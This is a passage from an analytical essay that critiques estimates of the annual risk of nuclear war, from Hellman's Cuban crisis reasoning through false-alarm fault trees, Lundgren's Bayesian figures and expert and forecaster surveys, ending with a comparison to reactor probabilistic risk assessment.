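Choosing Cuba also created a bias, because Hellman chose it for having had the worst crisis. An analyst who had chosen a place at random would probably have counted no major crises. The bias disappears if we treat the 2% as the rate of major crises worldwide, but then we can't add much for major crises elsewhere. Hellman's 2021 chapter counts only one major crisis since 1955, which gives a worldwide rate of 1.5% a year, less than his 2008 figure for Cuba alone.

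### The odds that participants gave

No state has used a nuclear weapon against an enemy that could retaliate with one, so there is no record from which to count how often a crisis leads to nuclear use. Hellman relied instead on what Kennedy and his advisers said about the Cuban Missile Crisis.

| Participant | Position in 1962 | View of the danger |
|---|---|---|
| John F. Kennedy | President | The odds of war were between one in three and even |
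| Robert McNamara | Secretary of defence | Gave no number, but feared he might not live to see another Saturday night |
| McGeorge Bundy | National security adviser | About one in a hundred |
| Douglas Dillon | Treasury secretary | No real risk of a nuclear exchange |

These men took part in the same deliberations, yet Kennedy's highest estimate is fifty times Bundy's. Kennedy's figure comes from his speechwriter, Theodore Sorensen, who published it after Kennedy's death. Hellman thinks Kennedy meant it, because during the crisis Kennedy ordered the families of White House staff to leave Washington or stay near a telephone. McNamara was no less alarmed in later years, and Toton (2019) quotes him as saying that the world came "within a hair breadth of nuclear war".

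The calculation also depends on what Kennedy meant by "war", which is unclear. Hellman needs the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon, so Kennedy's odds are too high if he meant a conventional war and too low if he meant full-scale nuclear war. Hellman says these possibilities tend to balance. But if Kennedy meant full-scale nuclear war, the calculation should not include its fourth step, which reduces the figure by a further factor of two to ten.

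Hellman kept Kennedy's upper figure of 50% but raised the bottom of the range from Bundy's 1% to 10%. He argued that Bundy and Dillon were too optimistic because they didn't know about two kinds of Soviet nuclear weapons near the American forces.

### What Washington did not know

Americans learned of the nuclear torpedoes on the Soviet submarines only in 2002. According to one crew member, the captain who talked of striking back had also ordered his crew to arm the torpedo. In his 2021 chapter, Hellman suggests about a 25% chance that this incident could have led to nuclear use, since one of the two officers involved wanted to use the weapon.

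That figure is hard to defend as a measurement. The story depends on one man's memory, which became public forty years later, and Hellman adds the condition "if these reports are correct". We also can't get a probability by counting how many of the two officers favoured firing, because the incident attracts attention as a result of one of them wanting to fire, and so the sample was certain to include such an officer. The incident is still good evidence that the danger was real, and Bundy and Dillon could not have taken it into account.

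The battlefield weapons on Cuba are more important, because American leaders were close to ordering an invasion that would have triggered their use. Khrushchev had sent short-range nuclear weapons to the island to repel an invasion. Americans did not know this until 1992. McNamara later said that an invasion force "almost surely would have been met by nuclear fire", and that the United States would have had to respond with nuclear weapons.

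Hellman presents considerable evidence that an invasion was a serious possibility. Kennedy and nearly all of his advisers at first favoured air strikes followed by an invasion. On 19 October the army chief of staff, Earle Wheeler, told Kennedy that only bombing, a blockade and an invasion together could protect the country. Three days later, Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright pressed him to invade, and Fulbright argued that an invasion was less risky than a blockade because it would avoid a confrontation with Soviet ships. Kennedy's staff had prepared a second version of his television speech announcing that the air force had already attacked the missile sites. Even on 28 October, the day Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles, the Joint Chiefs of Staff recommended air attack followed by invasion.

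This evidence is a good reason to discount Dillon's opinion in particular. In the same remarks in which he said there was no real risk of a nuclear exchange, he recalled that military action seemed increasingly necessary and that "we might just have to go ahead". He was expecting military action without knowing that it was the step most likely to start a nuclear war.

If McNamara was right that an invasion would almost surely have met nuclear fire, then a chance of about one in ten that Kennedy would invade was enough on its own to make the chance of nuclear use about 10%. Other events added to the risk. On 27 October an American U-2 spy plane lost its way over the Arctic and entered Soviet airspace. Soviet fighters tried to intercept it, and the American fighters sent to protect it carried nuclear air-to-air missiles. An hour later a Soviet missile shot down another U-2 over Cuba and killed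 its pilot. Castro, convinced that an invasion was coming, suggested that Khrushchev strike the United States first. On this evidence, 10% seems a reasonable lower estimate of the chance that a crisis like the one in 1962 leads to nuclear use.

The same records also contain evidence of restraint. Kennedy kept the crisis secret for a week, which gave him time to see the danger of an attack and choose a blockade. He and his advisers had agreed to attack any missile site that shot down a U-2, but when one did, he held back, which infuriated the military. The Soviet defence ministry drafted an order that would have allowed General Issa Pliyev, the Soviet commander in Cuba, to use the battlefield weapons if an invasion began and he lost contact with Moscow. The order needed two signatures, and the defence minister never gave his. Hellman thinks Pliyev might have fired the weapons anyway under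 the pressure of an invasion.

Kennedy didn't know about the torpedoes or the battlefield weapons either. If this ignorance is a reason to raise Bundy's estimate, it is also a reason to raise Kennedy's, unless Kennedy's was already higher than the facts he had could justify. Hellman raised only the lower estimates. He may have been right, but using Bundy's 1% instead of 10% would lower the bottom of his 2008 range for full-scale war from 0.02% a year to 0.002%.

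### The estimate of 1% a year

Congress ordered a study of nuclear risk in 2020, and Hellman sent the study committee a shorter argument, which he repeated with some changes in his 2021 chapter. He asked which power of ten comes closest to the yearly risk of full-scale nuclear war, instead of multiplying the probabilities of the steps leading to it.

Hellman ruled out a 10% annual chance of deterrence failing because the world had gone sixty years without any use of nuclear weapons in war. At that rate, the chance of going sixty years without a failure is less than one in 500.

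Hellman ruled out an annual risk of 0.1% because it seems to imply a thousand years of safety. His 2021 chapter supports this by counting one major crisis in 66 years, a rate that would produce about fifteen in a thousand years. Given how dangerous the 1962 Cuban Missile Crisis was, he thinks at least one of the fifteen would likely end in nuclear war.

This leaves 1%, within his range of a third of a percent to 3%. He also reports asking about a thousand people over ten years, the vast majority of whom agreed that 10% seemed too high and 0.1% too low. A formal poll in 2018 found something similar. These answers show that many people share his intuition, but most of them presumably had no independent evidence about the yearly risk.

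Hellman gives several reasons for abandoning the longer calculation. Each step in a chain needs its own estimate, and he thinks fewer estimates leave less room for error and unconscious bias. He credits Scouras with pointing out that the simpler argument suited an early study better, and that keeping bias out of a full chain would take great care. He also thinks an order-of-magnitude estimate is enough to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In 2008 he had deliberately chosen cautious figures to avoid seeming alarmist, and he now wanted to be as accurate as possible.

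Combining the first two steps into one rate of major crises was a clear improvement, because separating them had added nothing. The other estimates are still part of the argument, but they are harder to see. Saying that one of fifteen crises would probably end in nuclear war requires a rough estimate of the chance that each one does. Hellman no longer states that chance in the argument, so a reader can't easily check whether it supports the conclusion.

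### Whether the argument supports 1%

The case against a 10% annual risk is strong. Hellman's only caveat is that if McNamara was right and the world has been lucky, even 10% might need to be reconsidered. Survival alone is much weaker evidence against somewhat lower figures. At 3% a year, the chance of sixty years without a nuclear war is about 16%, so that outcome would be unlikely but not extraordinary.

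Hellman's argument against an annual risk of 0.1% fails as he states it. At 0.1% a year, the chance of at least one nuclear war in a thousand years is 63%. Someone who believes the 0.1% estimate therefore already expects that one of the fifteen crises will probably end in war, and Hellman's conclusion gives that person no reason to raise the estimate.

One major crisis in 66 years is about 1.5% a year. At that rate, the yearly risk of nuclear war from major crises exceeds 0.1% if each crisis has more than about a 6.6% chance of ending in war, since 1.5% multiplied by 6.6% is 0.1%. Hellman's lower figure of 10% is only narrowly above this threshold. The table below shows the yearly risk for several chances of escalation, and its last column adds the Berlin crisis, which Leitenberg (1995) names beside Cuba as one of the well-known superpower crises.

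| Chance that a major crisis ends in nuclear war | One major crisis in 66 years (Cuba) | Two in 66 years (Cuba and Berlin) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% (Bundy's odds) | 0.015% a year | 0.03% a year |
| 10% (Hellman's lower figure) | 0.15% | 0.30% |
| 33% (Kennedy's lower odds) | 0.51% | 1.0% |
| 50% (the top of both ranges) | 0.76% | 1.5% |

Hellman's own inputs therefore give an annual risk of 0.15% to 0.76%. The low end is half his lower limit of 0.3%, and the high end is below 1%. With one major crisis in 66 years, an annual risk of 1% would require two in three such crises to end in nuclear war, which is above Kennedy's highest odds.

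The figures fall further if we include the step from the use of one weapon to full-scale war, which reduced the risk by a factor of two to ten in the 2008 paper. In the 2021 chapter, Hellman uses "nuclear war" and "full-scale nuclear war" interchangeably for simplicity, but acknowledges that a nuclear war could stay limited. If the 10% to 50% is the chance that someone uses a nuclear weapon, as it was in the 2008 paper, the yearly chance of full-scale war from major crises is 0.015% to 0.38%, and most of that range is below 0.3%.

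Hellman's reasoning about powers of ten also has a gap. When he says that the risk is about 1%, he means between a third of a percent and 3%. By the same convention, a risk of about 0.1% means between 0.03% and 0.3%. His argument rules out 10% and 0.1% only as exact figures, which leaves everything between them. To conclude that the risk is about 1%, he would also have to rule out values such as 0.15% and 0.25%.

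Counting more crises would help, but adding the Berlin crisis of October 1961 doubles the rate of crises and should raise the estimate by much less if Berlin was much less dangerous than Cuba. Hellman lists Berlin among the dangers of the Cold War, citing a US Army history according to which tensions "nearly escalated to the point of war" when Soviet and American tanks faced each other at Checkpoint Charlie. But the evidence that a major crisis has a 10% to 50% chance of ending in nuclear use comes almost entirely from Cuba, and nothing in his account of Berlin compares with the battlefield weapons or the torpedoes.

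Most of the remaining risk would have to come from smaller crises and accidents. Hellman suggests that the worst month of the Cuban crisis carried more than a tenth of all the risk since 1955, so much of the risk could have come from elsewhere. If that month had a 10% chance of ending in full-scale war and carried 15% of the total risk, the average over the 66 years would be 1% a year.

Hellman proposes adding lesser crises to the model and lists six from the past two decades, or about three every ten years: the attacks of 11 September 2001, the invasion of Iraq in 2003, the Georgian war of 2008, NATO's attack on Libya in 2011, the conflict in Ukraine from 2014 and Russian interference in the American election of 2016. If major crises contribute 0.5% a year, each lesser crisis would need about one chance in sixty of leading to nuclear war for them to supply the other 0.5%. That may be plausible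 for Ukraine, but it seems far too high for Libya or the election. Hellman suggests asking experts to estimate how severe such crises are, how often they occur and how likely they are to escalate. False alarms and other accidents could also make up part of the difference, but he doesn't estimate how much they add in his argument for 1%.

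## Estimates from false alarms, expert surveys and historical statistics

Barrett, Baum and Hostetler (2013), in *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War*, tried to calculate how much false alarms add to the risk of nuclear war between the United States and Russia. They define inadvertent war as one that begins when a government wrongly concludes that it is under nuclear attack and launches what it believes is a counterattack. Other researchers have used the whole historical record or asked experts and forecasters for estimates. The resulting figures for the risk of nuclear war range from 0.01% to 10% a year, partly because they cover different events.

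### Counting false alarms

American satellites detect the hot exhaust of missile launches, and radars detect missiles in flight. When one kind of sensor indicates a possible attack, operators at NORAD, the joint American and Canadian air defence command, hold a Missile Display Conference to investigate. If a second kind of sensor also indicates an attack, they call a Threat Assessment Conference. If they then have high confidence that the attack is real, they call a Missile Attack Conference and brief the president, who must decide whether to launch before the incoming warheads could prevent a coordinated response. Barrett and colleagues assume that Russia has a similar procedure.

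To turn this procedure into a probability, they drew a fault tree, a diagram engineers use to trace an accident back to its causes. The accident goes at the top and the events that could produce it go below. If any one of several events would be enough, the analyst joins them with OR and adds their rates. If several must occur together, the analyst joins them with AND and multiplies. In a quiet period, for example, inadvertent war requires a Threat Assessment Conference over a false alarm, a decision to promote it to a Missile Attack Conference, and a decision by leaders to launch, so these are joined with AND. A separate branch covers crises, and an OR at the top joins the two branches.

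Barrett and colleagues put crises in a separate branch because both countries would probably accept weaker evidence of an attack during a crisis. They assume that leaders need warnings from both kinds of sensor in a quiet period but from only one in a crisis. During a crisis, they also count any first-level alarm that operators cannot explain in time, because NORAD worried that saboteurs might have caused an unexplained sensor failure.

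The table gives their main inputs. The last two rows come from the paper's *Appendix and Supplement* (2013).

| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Missile Display Conferences in each country | 43 to 255 a year | American records, 1977–83 |
| Threat Assessment Conferences in each country | None in four years out of seven, two in each of the others | American records, 1977–83 |
| Yearly chance of a US–Russian crisis | 0 to 6%, most likely 2% | Hellman's one crisis and three possible initiating events in 50 years |
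| Length of a crisis | 13 to 30 days | The Cuban missile crisis |
| Chance that leaders launch on a false alarm in a quiet period | 0 to 100%, averaging one in three | One case, in 1995 |
| Chance that leaders launch on a false alarm in a crisis | 0 to 100%, all values equally likely | No cases |

The chance of explaining an alarm before leaders must decide how to respond depends heavily on how much time they have. Barrett and colleagues assume that operators need about three and a half minutes on average to explain a first-level alarm, and that the chance of an alarm remaining unexplained falls exponentially with time. If Russian leaders have 16 minutes, a typical value for land-based missiles coming from the United States, only about 1% of alarms remain unexplained when they must decide. If the warning is of a missile launched from a submarine near the Russian coast, they have almost no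 time, so nearly every alarm remains unexplained.

A computer then drew 10,000 sets of inputs from these ranges and calculated the yearly chance of war for each. The median was 0.9%, the mean was 2%, and 90% of the results fell between 0.02% and 7%. Barrett and colleagues also ran a version in which leaders never believe an alarm in a quiet period, which lowered the median to 0.3% and the mean to 1%, with a range from 0.001% to 5%.

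Even the narrower range covers a factor of 350, and the historical record does little to reduce it. Barrett and colleagues calculate that 37 years without an inadvertent nuclear war, from 1975 to 2012, would justify rejecting only best estimates above 8% a year.

The weakest part of the estimate is the probability that a leader decides to launch. No leader has launched on a false alarm, and Barrett and colleagues know of only one who explicitly considered it. In 1995 Russian radar operators took a Norwegian scientific rocket for a possible American missile, and President Boris Yeltsin decided not to respond. Barrett and colleagues first treat every launch probability as equally likely, then adjust for cases in which leaders declined. After n such cases the average probability is 1/(n + 2), which is one half with no cases and one third with one. These averages are high because there have been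 so few cases, not because of evidence that leaders are quick to launch. The estimated rate of war is proportional to this probability, so if a leader in a crisis would launch on one false alarm in a hundred, the crisis part of the risk is one fiftieth of what it would be with an average of one half.

The estimated risk from false alarms during crises also looks high given the assumed number of crises. The inputs imply an average of one US–Russian crisis about every 37 years, and the mean risk from false alarms in crises is about 1% a year, so roughly four in ten crises would end in nuclear war through false alarms alone. That is within the range Kennedy gave for all the dangers of the Cuban crisis together. The figure is so high partly because, at the recorded rates, a three-week crisis would produce about 17 first-level alarms across the two countries.

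Barrett and colleagues warn that their crisis rate is probably too high, since it comes mostly from the Cold War, and that they left out many ways for the system to fail. They also had to use alarm records that were thirty years old, because NORAD stopped releasing the figures in the mid-1980s. They trust ranges and comparisons more than any single number. In one comparison, the median risk falls from 0.9% to 0.3% a year if both countries credibly keep their missile submarines far from each other's coasts.

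They observe that their 0.9% is close to Hellman's 1%. The agreement is weak support for either figure, because they took the rate of crises from Hellman, and crises account for about half of their mean risk. His 1% is also meant to cover every cause of nuclear war, so if both figures are right, deliberate war and escalation add almost nothing to the risk from false alarms.

### Fourteen routes to war and no total

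Baum, de Neufville and Barrett (2018), in *A Model For The Probability Of Nuclear War*, extended the fault tree to nuclear war between any states and from any cause. They divide the causes into two groups. In one, a government knows that nobody has attacked it with nuclear weapons but strikes first because of some other threat. In the other, it strikes because it wrongly believes that a nuclear attack has already happened. The total yearly rate of nuclear war is

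(T × p) + (F × q)

where T is the yearly rate of threats that could provoke a deliberate first strike, p is the chance that one of them does, F is the yearly rate of false beliefs that an attack has happened, and q is the chance that one of those leads to a launch.

The first group contains six scenarios, in which a war that a nuclear state fights directly, a proxy war or a crisis without fighting escalates either intentionally or inadvertently. The second group contains eight scenarios. Four begin with a nuclear explosion that is not an act of war: an unauthorised launch, a bomb built by terrorists, an accident at home or an accident abroad. The other four begin with a false alarm caused by a military exercise, a harmless event such as a rocket launch, a human error or a technical fault.

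Baum and colleagues then collected 60 historical incidents and assigned them to the scenarios. The incidents include the Second World War, the only nuclear war so far. In 1960 a new American radar system mistook the rising moon for a Soviet missile attack. In 1966 a short circuit in a display caused a French bomber to take off with a live nuclear weapon. In 2014 the Islamic State tried to buy "red mercury", a supposed nuclear material that does not exist.

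Baum and colleagues did not calculate a total probability of nuclear war, because they would first have needed to judge how close each incident came to war. Some historians find many close calls since 1945, while others find none. Baum and colleagues concluded that any figure they produced would involve "considerable guesswork" and would probably be badly wrong. They still think researchers could quantify the risk by studying each step in more detail.

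The number of incidents is also a poor substitute for a probability. The list contains more American incidents than others partly because the United States is more open about them, and the list covers conventional wars much more thoroughly than nuclear terrorism. Baum and colleagues found no incidents for two scenarios, accidental explosions abroad and inadvertent escalation from a proxy war. The first gap depends on how they sorted the cases, since they counted the 1968 crash of a nuclear-armed American bomber in Greenland as an accident on home soil.

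Eleven of the fourteen scenarios involve some kind of mistake, which Baum and colleagues see as a reason to question the reliability of deterrence. This count doesn't measure how much of the danger comes from mistakes, because a single scenario, such as deliberate escalation from a crisis, could be more dangerous than all the others combined. The scenarios' risks also tend to rise together, because international tension makes wars more likely to escalate and false alarms more believable.

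### Lundgren's estimate for the Cold War

Lundgren (2013), in *What Are the Odds?*, did calculate a total risk of nuclear war for the 66 years after 1945. He used Bayes' theorem, a rule for revising a probability using new evidence. Suppose an urn contains black and red balls in unknown proportions. We start with a view of the likely proportions, called the *prior*. If we draw a black ball, we use the theorem to work out how far to shift our view towards urns that are mostly black. The revised view is called the *posterior*. Lundgren treated each year without nuclear war as a draw and examined three pathways to nuclear war.

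Lundgren's first pathway is a crisis that leads directly to war. He averaged Kennedy's and Bundy's odds for the Cuban crisis to get a prior of 21.3%. He assumed that war would require a major military provocation, such as an American invasion of Cuba, and that half of these provocations would lead to nuclear war. No such provocation occurred in 1962, which cut the estimate to 11.5%. The reduction is large because he gave the prior little more weight than a single observation. He then assumed that all the other Cold War crises together were as dangerous as a second Cuban crisis. They also passed without war, so the estimate fell to 7.5% for each of the two, or 14.3% for both together.

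His second pathway is a mishap that someone mistakes for an attack. He started from a list of twenty American mishaps compiled by Alan Phillips, a radiologist who campaigned to abolish nuclear weapons, and assumed that the Soviet Union had about as many. He weighted each mishap by how easily it could be mistaken for an attack, giving a false missile warning ten times the weight of an ordinary peacetime mishap. The weights add up to 100 units. Starting from a prior of a 10% chance of a mistake per unit and counting one actual mistake, he estimated the chance at 1.4% per unit. He then multiplied by his own estimates of the chance that a mistaken belief would lead to war, which run from 10% for an ordinary peacetime mishap to 76% for the most alarming missile warnings. This gave a 34.9% chance of war from mishaps during the Cold War.

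Lundgren's third pathway is a conventional war between great powers that turns nuclear. Between 1855 and 1945, 80 years started with no general war under way, and two general wars began in those years, a rate of 2.5% a year. He assumed that nuclear weapons deter some unknown share of such wars, and raised his estimate of that share from 50% to 65% because none had occurred since 1945. He also assumed that 65% of general wars would become nuclear, which gave a 19.2% chance of nuclear war by this route.

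Lundgren published two totals for the risk of nuclear war. The smaller, 44.3%, covers only the crises and mishaps that happened. The larger, 60.9%, also covers conventional war, and it allows for crises and mishaps that could have happened but did not, such as a Cuba-like crisis in the late 1970s or 1980s, when leaders were under more pressure to launch on warning. Allowing for these raises the risk from mishaps to 44.1% and changes the risk from crises to 13.4%. The chance of avoiding nuclear war by all three routes is then 0.866 × 0.559 × 0.808, or 39.1%. Lundgren places almost all of the 60.9% in the 44 years of the Cold War, which works out to 2.1% a year. The smaller total works out to 1.3% a year.

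The one actual mistake in the second pathway greatly raises the estimated risk. On 26 September 1983 a Soviet early-warning satellite reported five American missiles, and the duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors it was a false alarm. He had no technical proof, but thought it illogical for the United States to attack with only five. Lundgren counts the incident as a mistake by the Soviet command system because its equipment and procedures would normally have sent the warning up as genuine. Without the incident, the risk from mishaps falls from 34.9% to 14.6%, and the smaller total from 44% to about 27%.

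His own definition makes this choice questionable. His second pathway starts with a mistake that nobody corrects before leaders decide whether to retaliate, and Petrov corrected this one. But another officer might have passed the warning on, so counting the incident as zero would ignore how much depended on Petrov's judgment. A fair count is probably between zero and one, which puts the smaller total between 27% and 44%.

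When Lundgren halves or doubles all ten of his main assumptions, the larger total ranges from 16.4% to 94.7%, or from 0.4% to 6.5% a year. As support, he cites a 1980s study by the political scientist Michael Wallace and two colleagues, which he says found a roughly 50% chance of inadvertent war during a thirty-day crisis. According to Barrett and colleagues, however, the study estimated only the chance of a serious false alarm that nobody resolves in time. Turning that into a chance of war requires the same unknown probability of launch that weakens their own model.

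*Time to Nuclear Armageddon* (Graves, 2019) makes a simpler statistical estimate from only two major incidents, the Cuban crisis and the false alarm of 1983. One further incident in the 57 years after 1962 suggests an average gap of 57 years. Graves gives each incident a 30% to 60% chance of causing a nuclear war and nuclear winter, the global cooling that smoke from burning cities might cause, and reports an 11% chance of such a war within 40 years, or about 0.3% a year. His inputs, taken at face value, seem to give a higher figure. An average chance of 44% per incident, with one incident every 57 years, comes to 0.8% a year, or about 27% over 40 years.

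### Official estimates and individual guesses

*War likelihood estimates (USG and insurance)* (2022), a compilation signed only with initials, cites estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war that American officials and their advisers made throughout the Cold War. A RAND economist writing about war damage insurance in 1953 used 10%. By the early 1960s the consensus at RAND was about 1%. In 1970 the median estimate was 0.5% at the Joint Chiefs of Staff and 1% at the Office of Civil Defense. Both means were twice the medians, which suggests that a minority thought the danger was much greater. In 1983 the Federal Emergency Management Agency put the risk at 0.1% or less.

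The last figure dates from 1983, the year of Petrov's false alarm. That November, Soviet leaders also became worried that Able Archer, a NATO exercise simulating a nuclear attack, might be cover for a real one. How close they came to acting is still disputed, but American officials who estimated the risk that year, like Bundy in 1962, could not have taken into account what was happening on the Soviet side.

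The compilation also includes a 2018 estimate from Lloyd's, the London insurance market, which put the odds of the simultaneous bombardment of every principal city in the United States, Russia and China at one in 910 years, or 0.11% a year. Lloyd's does not insure against a third world war and published the figure as a public service, so it would not lose money on claims if the estimate were too low.

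Most of the individual estimates Scouras collected are about terrorism rather than war. Besides Allison and Garwin, he lists William Perry, a former secretary of defence, who gave even odds of a terrorist nuclear explosion within a decade, and the physicist David Albright, who gave 1%. Matthew Bunn, a specialist in nuclear security, calculated 29% for a decade, and Mueller calculated less than one in a million for each attempt. We cannot convert Mueller's figure to a yearly probability without knowing how many attempts to expect.

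Scouras questions the validity of all these figures because they differ so much and come from intuition or very simple analysis. He also notes that people who rely on intuition tend to choose either 1% or 50%. They may be using these numbers to mean "unlikely" and "quite possible" rather than to report a measurement.

He makes a similar criticism of a 2005 survey by Senator Richard Lugar's office, which asked 79 experts for the probability of a nuclear attack somewhere in the world within ten years. Their answers ran from 0 to 100%. Only 18 chose the most popular range, 1% to 9%, and there was a second peak at 50% to 59%. The survey did nothing to control bias and did not ask for reasons. Barrett and colleagues suspect that its design pushed the answers upwards.

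### Surveys and forecasts combined

Rethink Priorities' *How likely is a nuclear exchange between the US and Russia?* (2019), by Luisa Rodriguez, combines several kinds of evidence. It estimates a 1.1% annual chance of any nuclear war and a 0.38% annual chance of one between the United States and Russia.

The 1.1% matches a plain average of four figures:

- 1.4% a year from history, because there has been one nuclear war in the 74 years since 1945.
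- 2.2% from the Lugar survey, whose median answer was 20% over ten years.
- 0.39% from a 2008 survey by Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, which asked experts for the chance that nuclear wars would kill at least a million people by 2100.
- 0.40% from superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments, who in 2018 gave a 1% chance that a state would kill at least one person in a nuclear attack before 2021.

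Half of the average therefore comes from the Lugar survey, which includes terrorist attacks, and almost a third comes from Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Rodriguez acknowledges that in 1945 the United States had no reason to fear nuclear retaliation, so the historical figure probably overstates the risk today. If we remove both estimates, the average falls to 0.4%.

The 0.38% for a US–Russian war matches the average of three figures: Barrett and colleagues' median of 0.9% for inadvertent war, 0.24% from a 2015 survey of 50 national security experts by the Project for the Study of the 21st Century, and the superforecasters' estimate of 0.01% for a fatal nuclear attack on Russia. Barrett and colleagues' model supplies more than three quarters of the total, so most of this synthesis depends on an assumption about how readily leaders would launch.

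For *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?* (2024), the Forecasting Research Institute asked 110 nuclear experts and 41 experienced forecasters to estimate the chance that nuclear weapons would kill at least ten million people by 2045. The median expert gave 5% and the median forecaster 1%. Unlike the surveys Rodriguez used, this one took place after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022.

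### The estimates on one footing

We convert a probability P over n years into an annual one by reversing the compounding formula, which gives 1 − (1 − P)^(1/n). An estimate of 20% over ten years becomes 2.2% a year. We converted every figure in the table that was not already an annual probability.

| Event | Source | Period | Published figure | Annual probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorist nuclear explosion | Albright; Bunn; Allison and Perry | A decade from 2004–07 | 1%; 29%; 50% | 0.1%; 3.4%; 6.7% |
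| Terrorist nuclear explosion in an American or European city | Garwin | 2007 | Annual | 20% |
| Any nuclear attack, including terrorism | Lugar survey, median | 2004–14 | 20% | 2.2% |
| Any nuclear war | Historical frequency | 1945–2019 | One in 74 years | 1.4% |
| Any nuclear war | Rethink Priorities | 2019 | Annual | 1.1% |
| Nuclear attack by a state, at least one death | Superforecasters | 2018–20 | 1% | 0.40% |
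| At least 1 million deaths | Oxford survey | 2008–2100 | 30% | 0.39% |
| At least 10 million deaths | Forecasting Research Institute: experts; forecasters | 2024–45 | 5%; 1% | 0.24%; 0.05% |
| At least 1 billion deaths | Oxford survey | 2008–2100 | About 10% | 0.12% |
| Nuclear war between the major powers | Lundgren: larger total; smaller total | 1945–89 | 60.9%; 44.3% | 2.1%; 1.3% |
| Inadvertent US–Russian war | Barrett and colleagues, median | 2013 | Annual | 0.9% (0.02% to 7%) |
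| Nuclear exchange between NATO and Russia | 2015 survey, median | 2015–35 | 4.7% | 0.24% |
| US–Russian nuclear war | Rethink Priorities | 2019 | Annual | 0.38% |
| Fatal nuclear attack on Russia | Superforecasters | 2018–20 | 0.03% | 0.01% |
| Full-scale war from a Cuban crisis | Hellman, 2008 | From 2008 | Annual | 0.02% to 0.5% |
| Full-scale war from any cause | Hellman, 2021 | Current risk | Annual | About 1% |
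| Nuclear war and nuclear winter | Graves | 2019–59 | 11% | 0.3% |
| Nuclear war, extent unspecified | RAND | 1953; early 1960s | Annual | 10%; 1% |
| Nuclear war, extent unspecified | Joint Chiefs; Office of Civil Defense, medians | 1970 | Annual | 0.5%; 1% |
| Nuclear war, extent unspecified | Federal Emergency Management Agency | 1983 | Annual | 0.1% or less |
| Bombardment of all principal American, Russian and Chinese cities | Lloyd's | 2018 | Once in 910 years | 0.11% |

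The conversion assumes a constant risk, which makes annual figures derived from long-period estimates too low. In the earlier example, where the yearly risk is equally likely to be 0.1% or 1.9%, the 47% chance over a century converts to 0.64% a year, although the expected risk for the next year is 1%. The Oxford survey's estimates cover 92 years, so the converted figures may understate the risk its respondents expected in the next year.

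The estimates differ less when they cover the same event. The Lugar survey's 2.2% a year is more than five times the superforecasters' 0.40%, but 79% of its respondents expected any attack to come from terrorists. Counting only the other 21% gives about a 4% chance of an attack by a government over ten years, or 0.4% a year, the same as the superforecasters' figure. The estimates also depend on the number of deaths. The Oxford respondents thought a war that killed a billion people was about a third as likely as one that killed a million.

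Estimates disagree more when they all concern the same event, a nuclear war between the United States and Russia. Barrett and colleagues counted only wars that begin with a false alarm, which should be less likely than a US–Russian nuclear war from any cause. Yet their median of 0.9% is almost four times the 2015 survey's figure and ninety times the superforecasters'. The superforecasters were forecasting less than three years ahead with no crisis under way, but the lack of a crisis would explain only a factor of about two, because about half of the mean risk in the false-alarm model arises in quiet periods. Most of the gap is therefore real disagreement, and much of it is probably about whether a leader would launch on a false alarm.

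The Forecasting Research Institute's study gives the clearest measure of disagreement between experts and forecasters, because both groups answered the same question at the same time. The median expert's answer was five times the median forecaster's.

Several of the figures fall near 1%, but they are not independent. Hellman and Lundgren both relied on what Kennedy and Bundy said about the Cuban crisis. Barrett and colleagues took their crisis rate from Hellman, and Rodriguez's figure for a US–Russian war comes mostly from Barrett and colleagues. If historians concluded that the Cuban crisis was much less dangerous than Kennedy believed, most of these estimates would have to fall.

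## Applying reactor safety analysis to an opponent who reacts

Hellman's accident chains and the fault trees of Barrett and colleagues both come from engineering. Nuclear engineers use probabilistic risk assessment (PRA) to estimate how often a reactor will have a kind of accident it has never had. They can do this because they know a lot about how pumps, valves and generators fail. Rival nuclear powers are harder to analyse, mainly because each changes its behaviour in response to the other.

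### How engineers assess a reactor

A reactor that has shut down still produces heat, and if nothing removes it, the fuel overheats and may melt. Engineers call this core damage. They first list initiating events that could lead to it, such as a loss of grid power. For each one they draw an event tree, which branches wherever a safety system might work or fail. Each path through the tree is a possible accident sequence. To estimate the chance that a safety system fails, they draw a fault tree and fill it in with the failure records of similar parts at many plants.

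In this example with invented figures, a plant loses grid power once every twenty years on average, or 0.05 times a year. It has two emergency diesel generators, either of which can run the cooling pumps, and each fails 2% of the time. If the failures are independent, both fail 0.04% of the time. In one out of ten such cases, operators can't restore power before the fuel overheats. The frequency of this chain of events is 0.05 × 0.0004 × 0.1, or two in a million per year.

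But one flood or one batch of bad fuel could stop both generators. Suppose that one in twenty of each generator's failures has a cause that stops the other as well. These shared causes disable both generators 0.1% of the time, which engineers call the *common-cause* term, and separate failures coincide another 0.036% of the time. The chain is now more than three times as likely, at 6.8 in a million. A third generator would make the chain fifty times less likely if all failures were independent, but it would reduce the risk by only about a quarter if the shared causes stopped it too.

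Adding up all the chains gives the *core-damage frequency* per reactor-year, which is one reactor operating for one year.

| Initiating event | Times per year | Chance that it leads to core damage | Core damage per million reactor-years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss of grid power | 0.05 | 0.0136% | 6.8 |
| Failure of the normal cooling pumps | 0.5 | 0.001% | 5.0 |
| Large pipe break | 0.0005 | 0.2% | 1.0 |
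| Total | | | 12.8 |

The total chance of core damage is about one in 78,000 per reactor-year. With 400 such reactors, the chance of at least one core-damage accident would be about 0.5% a year and 18.5% over forty years. The table also shows where to spend money, since losing grid power would still be a larger danger than pipe breaks even if pipe breaks were three times as common as assumed.

### The forecasts and the accident record

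The American *Reactor Safety Study* of 1975, the first large assessment of this kind, put the chance of a core melting at about one in 20,000 per reactor-year. The world's power reactors have now run for roughly 20,000 reactor-years, so we would expect about one such accident at that rate. There have been three major ones (Three Mile Island in 1979, Chernobyl in 1986 and Fukushima in 2011). Three or more would happen about 8% of the time if the expected number were one, so the record suggests, but doesn't prove, that the forecast was too low. Counting partial meltdowns at early reactors would strengthen this evidence, but excluding Chernobyl would weaken it, and the study examined American designs, which were very different from Chernobyl's.

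The total is five if we count damaged reactors instead of accidents, because three reactors melted down at Fukushima. One tsunami cut off emergency power to all three, so they were not independent trials. At Chernobyl, operators had disabled safety systems for a test. Analysts find shared causes and human decisions like these harder to predict than the failure of a worn pump.

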